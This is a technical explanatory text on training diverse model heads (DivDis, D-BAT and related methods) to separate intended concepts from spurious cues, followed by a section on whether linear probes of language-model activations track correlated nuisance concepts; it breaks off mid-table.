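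Training minimises a sum of three losses. The *label loss* L_i is the usual measure of head i's error on the labelled pictures, so reducing it makes every head fit the training data.

The *mutual information* between heads i and j measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's on the unlabelled pictures:

I(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p_i(a) p_j(b)) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of labels (a, b), where p(a, b) is the share of pictures that head i labels a and head j labels b, and p_i(a) and p_j(b) are the shares for each head separately. In practice, the program averages the heads' probabilities instead of counting labels. The mutual information is zero when the two heads' answers are statistically independent.

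A head could also make it zero by labelling every unlabelled picture "cow", because a constant answer reveals nothing. The third loss discourages this:

R_i = Σ p_i(a) log [ p_i(a) / p(a) ],

where p(a) is the share of pictures that the designers expect to have label a, often the share in the training data. The full objective is

Σ L_i + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ R_i,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two losses. Each training step costs about twice as much as an ordinary one because the network has to process two batches of pictures.

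Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background. Four rules fit the training data: "animal", "background", "both" and "either". Of the six possible pairs of rules, only "animal" and "background" are independent, with a mutual information of 0. "Animal" and "both" share 0.31 bits, and "both" and "either" share 0.12 bits. The objective therefore favours "animal" and "background", which is the pair we want.

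Lee and colleagues also trained two heads to classify points on a plane where either coordinate alone could predict the labels. The heads first learned similar boundaries, then diverged until each used a different coordinate. With 20 heads, the boundaries covered the whole range of straight lines that fitted the data.

### Why the heads should be independent

Rewarding the heads for disagreeing as often as possible would not ensure that they learn different features, because a rule and its negation use the same feature. Suppose both heads classify pictures only by the ground, and one of them reverses its answers on the unlabelled pictures. The heads then disagree on every unlabelled picture, although neither has learned anything about animals. Their mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for two identical heads, so DivDis penalises both pairs equally.

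This creates a problem when the unlabelled set contains only mismatched pictures. The "animal" and "background" rules then give opposite answers on all of them, so DivDis penalises that pair too. If each rule gives its two labels equally often, and the rules agree on a share r of the unlabelled pictures, their mutual information in bits is

I = 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

This is 0 at r = 0.5 and rises to 1 at r = 0 and r = 1. When one of the rules is the intended one, r is the spurious ratio of the unlabelled set. DivDis therefore works best when the correlation disappears in the new data, and less well when it reverses.

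### Choosing a head

After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree, measured as the sum of |f_i(x) − f_j(x)| over all pairs of heads, where f_i(x) is head i's prediction for picture x. A person labels the m pictures with the most disagreement, and the program keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels.

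A person could also label a random sample, which has the advantage that the work can start before training. For N heads, they prove that

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to find the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best head and the next best. With two heads and a 5% risk of failure, a gap of 50 percentage points requires 36 labels, and a gap of 10 points requires 877.

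A person can sometimes choose between heads without labelling new data. Lee and colleagues used heat maps that show which parts of a picture influence each head. For pictures that join a handwritten digit to a vehicle, the maps highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. Anyone who knew the labels referred to vehicles could pick the right head from the heat maps for one training picture.

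All these methods can choose only from the heads that training produced. Suppose the two heads learned "background" and "either". They disagree about a cow on sand, and the label "cow" favours "either". But both heads call a camel on grass a cow, so that picture comes last in the ranking and probably never gets a label. When two heads disagree on a two-way question, one of them has to be right, so a single label will always seem to support one of them, even if both learned the wrong concept. It's therefore worth testing the winner on some pictures where the heads agree.

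### Benchmarks with a complete correlation

To test DivDis, Lee and colleagues removed every example that broke the correlation from the training sets of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. For CelebA they also chose new pairs of attributes, such as an open mouth as the label and lipstick as the unwanted cue. They used the original validation sets, without labels, as the unlabelled data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

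| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA: open mouth, lipstick | CelebA: attractive, smiling | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 41.1% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% | 59.8% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 61.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 68.5% | 71.5% |

As expected, JTT and Group DRO did poorly without exceptions in the training data. DivDis also had the unlabelled pictures and 16 labels, which they lacked. In a fairer comparison, other methods also had labelled examples from the new data. DivDis did better with 4 such labels than ordinary training and last-layer retraining did with 128.

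The loss that rewards disagreement seems to matter more than having two models. In a separate comparison on Waterbirds, two independently trained networks reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the scenery. The loss that penalizes constant answers had a smaller effect. Without it, DivDis still reached 77.5% on Waterbirds and did slightly better than with it on both CelebA tasks in the table.

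DivDis didn't always outperform other methods. When the label was wavy hair and the unwanted cue was high cheekbones, its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for Group DRO.

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on Shah and colleagues' images, each of which joins a digit and a vehicle. On new combinations labelled by vehicle, ordinary training, JTT and Group DRO did no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy. One label was enough to pick the better head when the program chose which image to label, and 32 were enough when the images were chosen at random.

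A harder version puts four small pictures in a square: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing, and a photograph of an animal or vehicle. All four match the label in training. The table shows the best head's accuracy for each part of the square. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
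| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper limit | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two, but they still learned almost nothing from the photograph. So when one concept is much harder to learn than the others, every head can fail to learn it, even if there are as many heads as concepts.

### When the correlation has exceptions

On the original Waterbirds and CelebA, whose training sets contain some exceptions, the comparison with JTT depends on how the researchers choose their settings. The table again gives worst-group accuracy.

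| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

DivDis needs less help with tuning, which is useful when group labels are unavailable. When they are available, JTT does 26 points better on CelebA, probably because gender alone predicts hair colour badly in the CelebA training set, so there aren't two well-fitting rules for the heads to learn. Lee and colleagues say that DivDis won't produce different heads when only one function can fit the training data well.

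Medical images provide a less artificial test. On the Camelyon17 tumour slides, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues didn't start from a specific pair of rival rules here, so it is hard to tell which concepts the heads separated.

The chest X-ray experiment targeted a specific rival feature, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have the tube in their chest, so a classifier can learn to detect it instead. Accuracy here means the probability that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. DivDis raised it from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a tube and lowered it from 0.904 to 0.902 for patients with one. These changes are in the expected direction but small, and the chosen head still did much better on patients with tubes.

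### Training one model after another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT. They train a first model in the ordinary way and then train a separate second model to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. For two classes, 0 and 1, the second model minimises

label loss − α × average of log [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ],

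where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for an unlabelled input, and α sets the importance of disagreement. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the models would give different answers if each picked a label at random according to its own probabilities.

The justification given for D-BAT is a worst-case argument. Suppose some rule is correct on both the training data and the new data. Because that rule fits the training data, the first model's error on the new data can't exceed its largest possible disagreement there with a rule that also fits the training data. Training a second model to disagree with the first on the new data is a way to look for the rule that disagrees most.

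They train the models in sequence because training both together was unstable and could lose the simplest rule, which may be the right one. DivDis instead trains all its heads at once, and the heads share most of their weights.

A short proof shows when D-BAT works. Suppose the first model has learned the background, and the unlabelled pictures show only cows on sand and camels on grass. The second model has to reverse the first model's answers on these pictures while keeping the training labels for cows on grass and camels on sand. It can do both only by classifying the animal. The proof depends on the unlabelled set containing no cows on grass or camels on sand.

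D-BAT reached 73.3% on the digits and vehicles, where ordinary training scored 50.0%. When the researchers replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabelled pictures with other things, such as frogs and cats, accuracy fell to 58.0%. A similar change to pictures that joined digits to clothing lowered accuracy less, from 94.8% to 89.0%. Unlabelled pictures can therefore help even if they don't contain the classes of interest, but how much they help varies.

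On Camelyon17, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabelled tissue came from the test hospital, and to 88.8% when it came from another hospital. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects in different styles, a single D-BAT model showed no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training.

The second model can also disagree uninformatively. If the unlabelled pictures look different from the training pictures, perhaps because they come from another camera, the model can learn to detect the source and reverse its answers only on the unlabelled pictures. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sources apart is easier than learning another feature. They had to use smaller values of α for larger networks, which learn this shortcut more easily. The best values ranged from one millionth to 1.

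Disagreement between the models can warn that an input is unfamiliar, even when nobody chooses between them. The researchers trained groups of four models on five classes of photographs and tested them on unfamiliar classes. Ordinary groups often gave an answer with more than 90% confidence, while most of the D-BAT groups' confidence scores were below 70%. D-BAT slightly lowered accuracy on the familiar classes, from 92.0% to 91.2%.

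### Comparing gradients

An earlier method, by Damien Teney and colleagues (2021), doesn't compare the models' answers. It compares their *gradients*, which show how each model's score would change if the input, or an internal representation of it, changed slightly. As Pagliardini and colleagues describe it, the method adds a penalty based on

∇g₁(x) · ∇g₂(x),

where g₁ and g₂ are the two models' scores for their top answers. The product is zero when the gradients are at right angles, so that the change that raises one score fastest leaves the other unaffected. The method applies the penalty to the training inputs and needs no unlabelled data.

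Two models can have gradients at right angles and still use the same concept. If one detects grass in the left half of the picture and the other in the right half, their gradients don't overlap, but both recognise cows by the grass. Teney and colleagues trained up to 96 models, which raises the chance that at least one is useful.

In Lee and colleagues' tests on the four-part pictures, the gradient method with 16 models scored 58.4% on the photograph, compared with 53.4% for DivDis with four heads. When they doubled the width and height of the pictures, the gradient method learned only the digit. With two models on the completely correlated Waterbirds, it reached 33.4%, about the same as independent training. The last two results come from a competing group's own version of the method, and two models are far fewer than it was designed for.

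### Two losses that want different data

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. They tested it on unlabelled points where the horizontal and vertical rules always give opposite answers. Minimising mutual information selected a diagonal boundary, while maximising disagreement selected the correct vertical one. But Lee and colleagues had used unlabelled points of all kinds, including ones where the two rules agree.

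The table shows how each loss scores the "animal" and "background" rules as a pair. It assumes that each rule gives its two labels equally often and, for D-BAT, that each model is 99% confident.

| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled set | DivDis: mutual information (bits) | D-BAT: agreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.92 |

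Lower scores are better within each column. D-BAT scores best for this pair when the correlation reverses, and DivDis scores best when it disappears.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) worked out what each method would learn in a simple case. Points lie in a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The true rule labels a point 1 if x₁ > 0, and the unwanted rule labels it 1 if x₂ < 0. Training contains only the upper left and lower right quarters of the square, where the rules agree. The first model has learned the unwanted rule, and the second must have a straight decision boundary through the centre. For DivDis, they used a sequential version that keeps the first model fixed.

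Suppose the unlabelled points come only from the upper right and lower left quarters, so the spurious ratio is 0. D-BAT has to reverse the first model's predictions on these points, so it labels the upper right 1 and the lower left 0. Together with the training labels, this gives the true rule. Sequential DivDis instead has to agree with the first model on half of these points, so it splits both quarters along the diagonal and learns x₁ > x₂.

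If the unlabelled points cover the whole square, the spurious ratio is 0.5. The true rule agrees with the first model on exactly half of these points, and sequential DivDis finds that rule. D-BAT trains a second model to predict the opposite of the first everywhere, and it learns x₂ > 0, which contradicts the training labels.

For ratios between 0 and 0.5, the sequential DivDis boundary makes an angle of

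β(r) = 90° − arctan[(1 − 2r)/(1 − r)]

with the horizontal. The true boundary is at 90°. From the areas on the wrong side of each boundary, we can work out the second model's accuracy over the whole square.

| Spurious ratio | D-BAT accuracy | Sequential DivDis boundary | Sequential DivDis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 45° | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 56° | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90° | 100% |

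In theory, D-BAT should fail abruptly, because a fully confident model has an infinite loss if it agrees with the first model on even one unlabelled point. But in Benoit and colleagues' experiments, which used a finite sample and less confident models, D-BAT's decision boundary turned gradually as the ratio rose.

The same pattern held for the digits and vehicles. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other ratios. Adjusting the weight on disagreement didn't make up for the wrong ratio. The effect was much smaller on CelebA with hair colour completely correlated with gender. Sequential DivDis scored 84.8% at a ratio of 0 and 86.1% at 0.5, while D-BAT scored 84.6% and 82.8%. Both fell to about 74% when the unlabelled set had the same complete correlation as the training set.

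DivDis scored 82.4% on Waterbirds with an unlabelled set in which half the birds were on mismatched backgrounds, the best ratio for the method. To measure this ratio in a new collection of pictures, a researcher would need the intended labels for at least a sample of them. A researcher who builds the unlabelled set can control the ratio, but has to know which cue to separate from the intended label. One of the attractions of DivDis was that it didn't require this knowledge.

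### HappyFaces and concept extrapolation

Unlabelled data from real use may contain only a few exceptions. Aligned AI, the company behind the staged tank example, built the HappyFaces benchmark for such cases. The company calls the general problem *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept from the narrow situations in training to new ones where its meaning is ambiguous.

The pictures show smiling or unsmiling faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them. In the labelled set, the word always matches the expression. The unlabelled set also contains mismatches, and their share is the *mix rate*, which is 1 minus the spurious ratio. The algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. It doesn't have to identify the one its designers want, because a person makes that choice.

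A person's answer to that question labels one picture and also shows which task the system was meant to learn. If someone labels a picture of a smiling face and the word "SAD" as happy, the system learns that its task was about expressions.

HappyFaces averages the accuracy of the two classifiers on a balanced test. If both classify by the word, one scores 100% and the other 50%, so only an average above 75% indicates that the algorithm has separated the concepts. The benchmark emphasises mix rates from 0% to 30%, whereas DivDis works best near 50%. Aligned AI reported that its method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%. It hadn't yet published the method when it released the benchmark, so other researchers could compare scores but couldn't examine the method.

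Much of the information comes from the unlabelled pictures. If an algorithm could sort them by appearance into the four combinations of word and expression, the labelled set would identify the two matched groups. That leaves four ways to label the two mismatched groups. Two of these give both groups the same label, and the other two are the word rule and the expression rule. The task becomes much harder when mismatches are too rare to form visible groups.

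In 2023 the company reported that an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) needed no new reward information to solve the version of CoinRun with misplaced coins. This result would extend the approach from classifying pictures, as in HappyFaces, to goals, because the ambiguity in CoinRun is about what the agent should try to achieve.

### The choice of network

A disagreement loss alone doesn't determine what the second model learns, because many rules disagree with the first model to the same degree. Benoit and colleagues tried DivDis and D-BAT with networks that differed in architecture and pretraining. On the completely correlated version of Waterbirds and on Office-Home, the best network beat the next best by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which would do well. The researchers always scored the better of the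 two hypotheses, so these differences came from training, not from choosing between hypotheses.

The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a training set on which two unwanted rules agreed with the true rule. A simple fully connected network tended to learn one unwanted rule, and a convolutional network tended to learn the other. The researchers then built two unlabelled sets. In each, one unwanted rule always gave the opposite answer to the true rule, and the other was unrelated to the true rule.

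| Unwanted rule that the unlabelled data reverse | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| The one the fully connected network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one the convolutional network prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled data, so the second model learns the true rule only if those data reverse the correlation the first model learned. A researcher who compared the two models on only one data set could draw the wrong conclusion about which is better.

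### Why more hypotheses may not help

If two hypotheses miss the intended concept, training more of them may not help. Benoit and colleagues increased the number from two to five, using the second-best network for each method. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's best hypothesis stayed at 57.1%, and the best DivDis hypothesis stayed between 48% and 52%. DivDis got worse with many more heads, up to 64.

This differs from the pictures with four parts, where four heads did better than two. Those pictures had four separate features by design, so the extra heads had features to learn. A photograph of a bird has no predefined set of features, and an additional head can satisfy the losses with a rule that no person would recognise.

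Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. For n new inputs with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses that all fit the training data, any two of which agree on at most half of the new inputs, and each of which is right on at most half of them. They assume the models are flexible enough to give the new inputs any labels.

Four new inputs are enough to show this. Write 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel", and suppose all four pictures show cows, so the correct answers are 1111. Now consider these seven hypotheses:

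`0000`, `0011`, `1100`, `0101`, `1010`, `0110`, `1001`

Any two of the seven hypotheses agree on at most two pictures. The hypothesis `0000` gets every picture wrong, and each of the others gets exactly two right. So none of the seven is better than guessing, even though they are very different from one another. The construction comes from error-correcting codes, which use messages chosen to differ in many places. It also works when the number of pictures is 8, 16 or any higher power of two.

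The result shows only that such a set exists, and training may not find it. In practice, the networks' inductive bias helps. Benoit and colleagues trained fresh networks on the labels from a diverse hypothesis and checked whether they agreed on new inputs. The networks largely agreed, which suggests that DivDis and D-BAT find rules that networks learn easily rather than arbitrary lists of answers. This explains how two hypotheses can be enough and why the choice of network matters so much.

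### When a loss misses a disagreement

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, examine whether losses of this kind actually maximise disagreement. In their general setup, a *critic* tries to agree with a reference model on the original data and disagree with it on new data. The simplest version of the quantity to maximise is

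share of new inputs on which they disagree − share of original inputs on which they disagree.

Training can't maximise these shares directly, because they jump whenever an answer changes and stay flat otherwise, so researchers use a smooth loss. A loss is *consistent* if minimising it also maximises the true share, given unlimited data and a fully flexible critic. Marchant and colleagues prove that two published losses, one by Rosenfeld and Garg and one by Ginsberg and colleagues, are inconsistent when there are more than two classes.

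The problem arises for inputs that occur in both data sets. Suppose there are five kinds of animal, the reference model answers "cow" for certain pictures, and such pictures are twice as common in the new data as in the original. The critic should disagree, because it gains twice as much on the new data as it loses on the original. But the loss from Ginsberg and colleagues rewards it for spreading probability evenly over the other four animals. Its total loss is lowest when it gives 1/3 to "cow" and 1/6 to each of the others, so its top answer is still "cow". With K classes, the critic wrongly keeps the reference model's answer whenever the pictures are between 1 and K − 1 times as common in the new data.

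Marchant and colleagues propose the loss

−log(1 − q),

where q is the probability that the critic gives to the reference model's answer. It no longer rewards an even spread, so the critic can put the remaining 2/3 on "horse" and disagree.

They present this loss as consistent for any number of classes, but the proof assumes that the critic disagrees whenever q is below one half, which is true for two classes but not for five. The loss depends only on q, so in the example it scores the even spread just as well, even though "cow" is still the top answer there. The new loss therefore allows the right answer, which the older one ruled out, but doesn't guarantee it.

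The new loss still did better in the experiments. It produced or tied for the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and data shift. Marchant and colleagues also used it to detect harmful changes in data about heart patients. With only 10 new patients, it raised the probability of ranking a harmful change above a harmless one from 0.82 to 0.91.

The inconsistency proof doesn't apply to DivDis or D-BAT. When D-BAT's first model assigns probability 1 to its answer, the disagreement loss reduces to −log(1 − q), the same as the proposed repair. With two classes, as in Waterbirds, the losses that Marchant and colleagues compare are all equivalent. The flaw matters more when researchers use a critic to estimate how wrong a model could be on new data. If the critic misses a disagreement, the estimate will be too low, and the model will seem to have no serious alternative.

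## What a probe's score tracks when concepts are correlated

A probe is a small classifier, so it can learn the wrong concept from ambiguous examples just as a large one can. Its score can also be a mixture of two concepts without losing any accuracy. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with a two-line argument. Let T be 1 if a text has the target concept and 0 if it doesn't. Let N be 1 or 0 in the same way for a *nuisance*, an attribute that is distinct from the target but correlated with it. For restaurant reviews, T could be good service and N good food. Now compare two scores:

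s₁ = T

s₂ = T + aN, where a is between 0 and 1.

With a = 0.5, the scores are as follows.

| Review | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service. But if someone rewrites a review so that the food is good instead of bad, s₁ stays the same and s₂ rises by 0.5.

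Researchers usually measure a probe's accuracy by its *AUROC*, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Both scores here have a perfect AUROC of 1 on any mixture of the four kinds of review. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a balanced test set can't reveal the flaw in s₂, as it would for a classifier that had learned only the background of cow pictures.

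### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with tests of ability and personality. Klein borrows Campbell and Fiske's 1959 distinction between *convergent* evidence, which shows that a measure responds to what it is supposed to measure, and *discriminant* evidence, which shows that it doesn't respond to something else.

Suppose a maths exam consists of long word problems. Its scores will correlate with reading ability across a whole school, but that alone isn't a flaw, because pupils who are good at one subject are often good at the other. The exam is flawed if better readers get higher marks than other pupils who are equally good at maths. Discriminant evidence therefore requires holding the target (here, maths ability) fixed while the nuisance (reading ability) varies.

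A probe's accuracy is convergent evidence, and the usual extra checks don't supply discriminant evidence. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these checks, the *control task*. Researchers give each word a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. This discounts whatever a probe gains by memorising words, but not what a service probe gains from remarks about food, because those remarks carry real information.

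Writing the examples carefully helps more. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins et al., 2026) generated sentences with and without a concept such as ambition from the same templates, so that a probe couldn't use sentence structure to predict the label. In its sample pair, one speaker aims to reach a million followers this year and the other needs the followers to see something. The first sentence is more ambitious, but it also contains a large number and a deadline. If such details are common in the ambitious sentences, a probe could use them and still pass the test.

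### Four targets and four nuisances

Klein measured how much this matters in practice, using four pairs of target and nuisance.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Usable edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB restaurant reviews | sentiment about service | sentiment about food | 86 of 210 |
| BiasBios biographies | surgeon or nurse | gender | 1,451 of 1,561 |
| Amazon product reviews | negative verdict | negation, such as "not" or "never" | 834 of 1,427 |
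| Amazon product reviews | negative verdict | first person, such as "I" or "my" | 736 of 1,083 |

BiasBios is a collection of short biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. The two are strongly correlated in the data, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

The probes use activations from two frozen language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At each of seven depths in each model, Klein averaged the activations over the words of each text and fitted ten linear probes. The simplest probe's direction is the average activation of the positive texts minus that of the negative texts. The others use logistic regression or a related method with various settings. This gives 70 standard probes for each model and pair of concepts, and Klein fitted each one to three different samples of 2,000 texts.

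The samples had one of three levels of correlation between target and nuisance:

ρ = P(N = 1 | T = 1) = P(N = 0 | T = 0), set to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

The spurious ratio ρ is the fraction of training texts on which the nuisance and the target agree, so at ρ = 0.9 they agree on 90% of the texts. At ρ = 0.5, the nuisance gives no information about the target.

The discriminant test requires pairs of texts that differ only in the nuisance. CEBaB already contains human edits that change the opinion about one aspect. For the biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. For the Amazon reviews, it made small edits, such as replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation.

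Two language models then judged each pair without being told which text had been edited or what was supposed to change. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the target was the same, that nothing else important had changed, and that the text still read fluently. Both also had to confirm that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein used a word list to check this. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

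One of the judges was the same model that had written the edits, so its approval alone would be weak evidence. Klein checked the procedure on CEBaB, where people had labelled the edited reviews. According to those labels, 94% of the accepted pairs were correct, compared with 83% of all the pairs judged, but the judges also rejected half of the correct pairs. The negation edits are the least reliable. Two other language models read a sample of the accepted edits; one rated 12% of them as wrong and the other 22%, mostly where the edit had added a negation.

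Klein computed the following measures for each probe:

- *Decodability* is the AUROC for T on held-out texts with the same ρ as the training set. This is the standard measure.
- *Leakage* is how well the score predicts N when T is fixed: ½ Σ |AUROC(s → N | T = t) − 0.5|, where the sum runs over t = 0 and t = 1.
- The *conflict score* is the AUROC for T on only those texts where T and N differ.
- *Nuisance sensitivity*, written CF_N, is the average change in s when an edit flips only N, divided by the average gap in s between texts with T = 1 and texts with T = 0.

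CF_N is 0 if the edits have no net effect on the score, and 1 if they move it as much as changing the target class would. It is positive when the score moves in the direction expected from the training correlation. For CEBaB, Klein also calculated CF_T, the same ratio for edits that flip the target.

### How much the scores moved

At ρ = 0.9, many probes were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, meaning their decodability differed from that probe's by less than 0.01. Their nuisance sensitivity varied much more. The table shows the range of CF_N among these probes.

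| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| CEBaB: service, food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| BiasBios: occupation, gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Amazon: verdict, negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Amazon: verdict, first person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

On the restaurant reviews, rewriting only the remarks about food moved Qwen's "service" scores between half and four-fifths of the way from one class to the other. Only nine Qwen probes and eight Gemma probes met the strict standard of equivalence on these reviews. On the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes met it, yet changing only the person's gender moved some of these probes' occupation scores more than four times as far as others'. Placebo edits shifted scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06.

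Among reasonably accurate probes, the more accurate ones tended to be less sensitive in some cases and more sensitive in others. The rank correlation between decodability and CF_N ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the concepts and the model.

Testing the probes' response to the target concept didn't show which ones also tracked a correlated concept either. The best CEBaB probes all responded strongly to edits of the service, with CF_T between 0.84 and 1.19, which is good convergent evidence, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

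Klein also trained probes for toxic comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. The judges rejected most of the edits, because replacing one group with another often changes what a comment claims. The conflict scores, which don't need edits, were below 0.5 for all the most accurate probes at ρ = 0.9. These probes tended to score harmless comments that mention the groups higher than toxic comments that don't.

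The probes' sensitivity to a nuisance does not seem to come from its natural link to the target, judging by the two Amazon nuisances, which involve the same kind of review. Negation is naturally linked to sentiment, appearing in 64% of ordinary negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both, at 66% and 68%. Yet with the same artificial correlation of 0.9, the probes were more sensitive to first person, with a median CF_N of 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

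Part of that gap is probably an artefact, because replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also makes the opinion harsher. The harsher wording raises the negative-verdict score and hides some of the reliance on negation. Compared with probes trained at ρ = 0.5, sensitivity increased by 0.11 to 0.16 for first person and by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. A probe can therefore come to depend on an attribute that is unrelated to the target outside its training set.

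### Training on decorrelated examples

Training the probe on examples in which the nuisance is unrelated to the target mostly fixes the problem. At ρ = 0.5, the most accurate probes for occupation and for both Amazon pairs had a CF_N within 0.08 of zero.

The restaurant reviews were harder. Some of the best Qwen probes still had a CF_N of 0.28, and the average understates how much the scores moved, because some edits raised them and others lowered them. The median shift was 0.25 when the sign was ignored and 0.07 when positive and negative changes could cancel. Placebo edits shifted the score by 0.06, but they also changed fewer words than the human rewrites did.

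A likely reason is that the model's own activations represent service and food in similar ways. Let d_T be the average change in activations when the service goes from bad to good, and d_N the average change when the food does. A probe that uses d_T as its direction has a class gap of d_T · d_T, and an edit to the food moves its score by d_T · d_N. The sensitivity is therefore

CF_N = (d_T · d_N) / (d_T · d_T).

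If the two vectors have the same length, this is the cosine of the angle between them. Klein measured cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 for service and food, where 0 would mean the directions are unrelated. The geometry predicted the sensitivity of these simple probes with an average error of 0.11. Logistic regression can find a direction that avoids most of the overlap, and on CEBaB the overlap affected it much less.

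In artificial data with no training correlation, raising the overlap increased CF_N by more than 0.8 while decodability changed by at most 0.03 for standard probes. Balancing the examples therefore removes the part of the problem caused by the training set but leaves the part caused by how the language model represents the two concepts.

### Choosing a probe by its conflict score

A researcher who has nuisance labels but no edited texts can still use the labels to choose among existing probes. At ρ = 0.9, Klein compared two ways of selecting a standard probe on a development set, by highest decodability and by highest conflict score. Selecting by conflict score instead of decodability lowered CF_N by 0.15 on CEBaB, by about 0.1 on BiasBios, and by 0.02 to 0.06 for first-person words. It made little difference for negation, where CF_N was already low. Average decodability never fell by more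 than 0.012.

However, a high conflict score doesn't show that a probe measures the target. In every text where T and N differ, N is the opposite of T, so a "service" probe that measures only how bad the food is (s = −N) would rank those texts perfectly.

A partial version of this error can even beat the correct score. Suppose each score also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. We can then calculate the measures for four possible probes.

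| Score, plus noise | Decodability at ρ = 0.9 | Conflict score | CF_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| T + 0.5N | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| T − 0.5N | 0.79 | 0.98 | −0.5 |
| −N | 0.16 | 0.92 | undefined |

The second probe has the highest decodability because food usually agrees with service in these data, so adding a little of it helps to compensate for the noise. The third has the highest conflict score because it weights food negatively, which helps on the conflict texts, where food and service disagree. The first probe does not score highest on either measure.

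The conflict score is therefore useful for choosing among probes that are also accurate on ordinary texts. This accuracy requirement rules out the probes in the last two rows. In Klein's experiment, the chosen standard probes still had a positive CF_N, so overcorrection wasn't a problem.

Leakage looks like a better criterion in principle, since it is lowest for the first probe and does not distinguish the second from the third. But when Klein chose the probe with the least leakage among those within 0.01 of the best decodability, the results were less consistent, and sensitivity to negation rose slightly.

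### Why a probe uses a feature it doesn't need

In the noisy example, the probe gains accuracy by using the nuisance. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) had already shown theoretically that a probe may use the nuisance even when there is no accuracy to gain. The paper assumes the most favourable conditions, in which the network keeps the concept and the nuisance in separate coordinates, and the concept's coordinates alone are enough to classify every training example correctly.

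Suppose we train a probe on four examples to read gender from activations with two coordinates, g for gender and p for profession.

| Person | g | p | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
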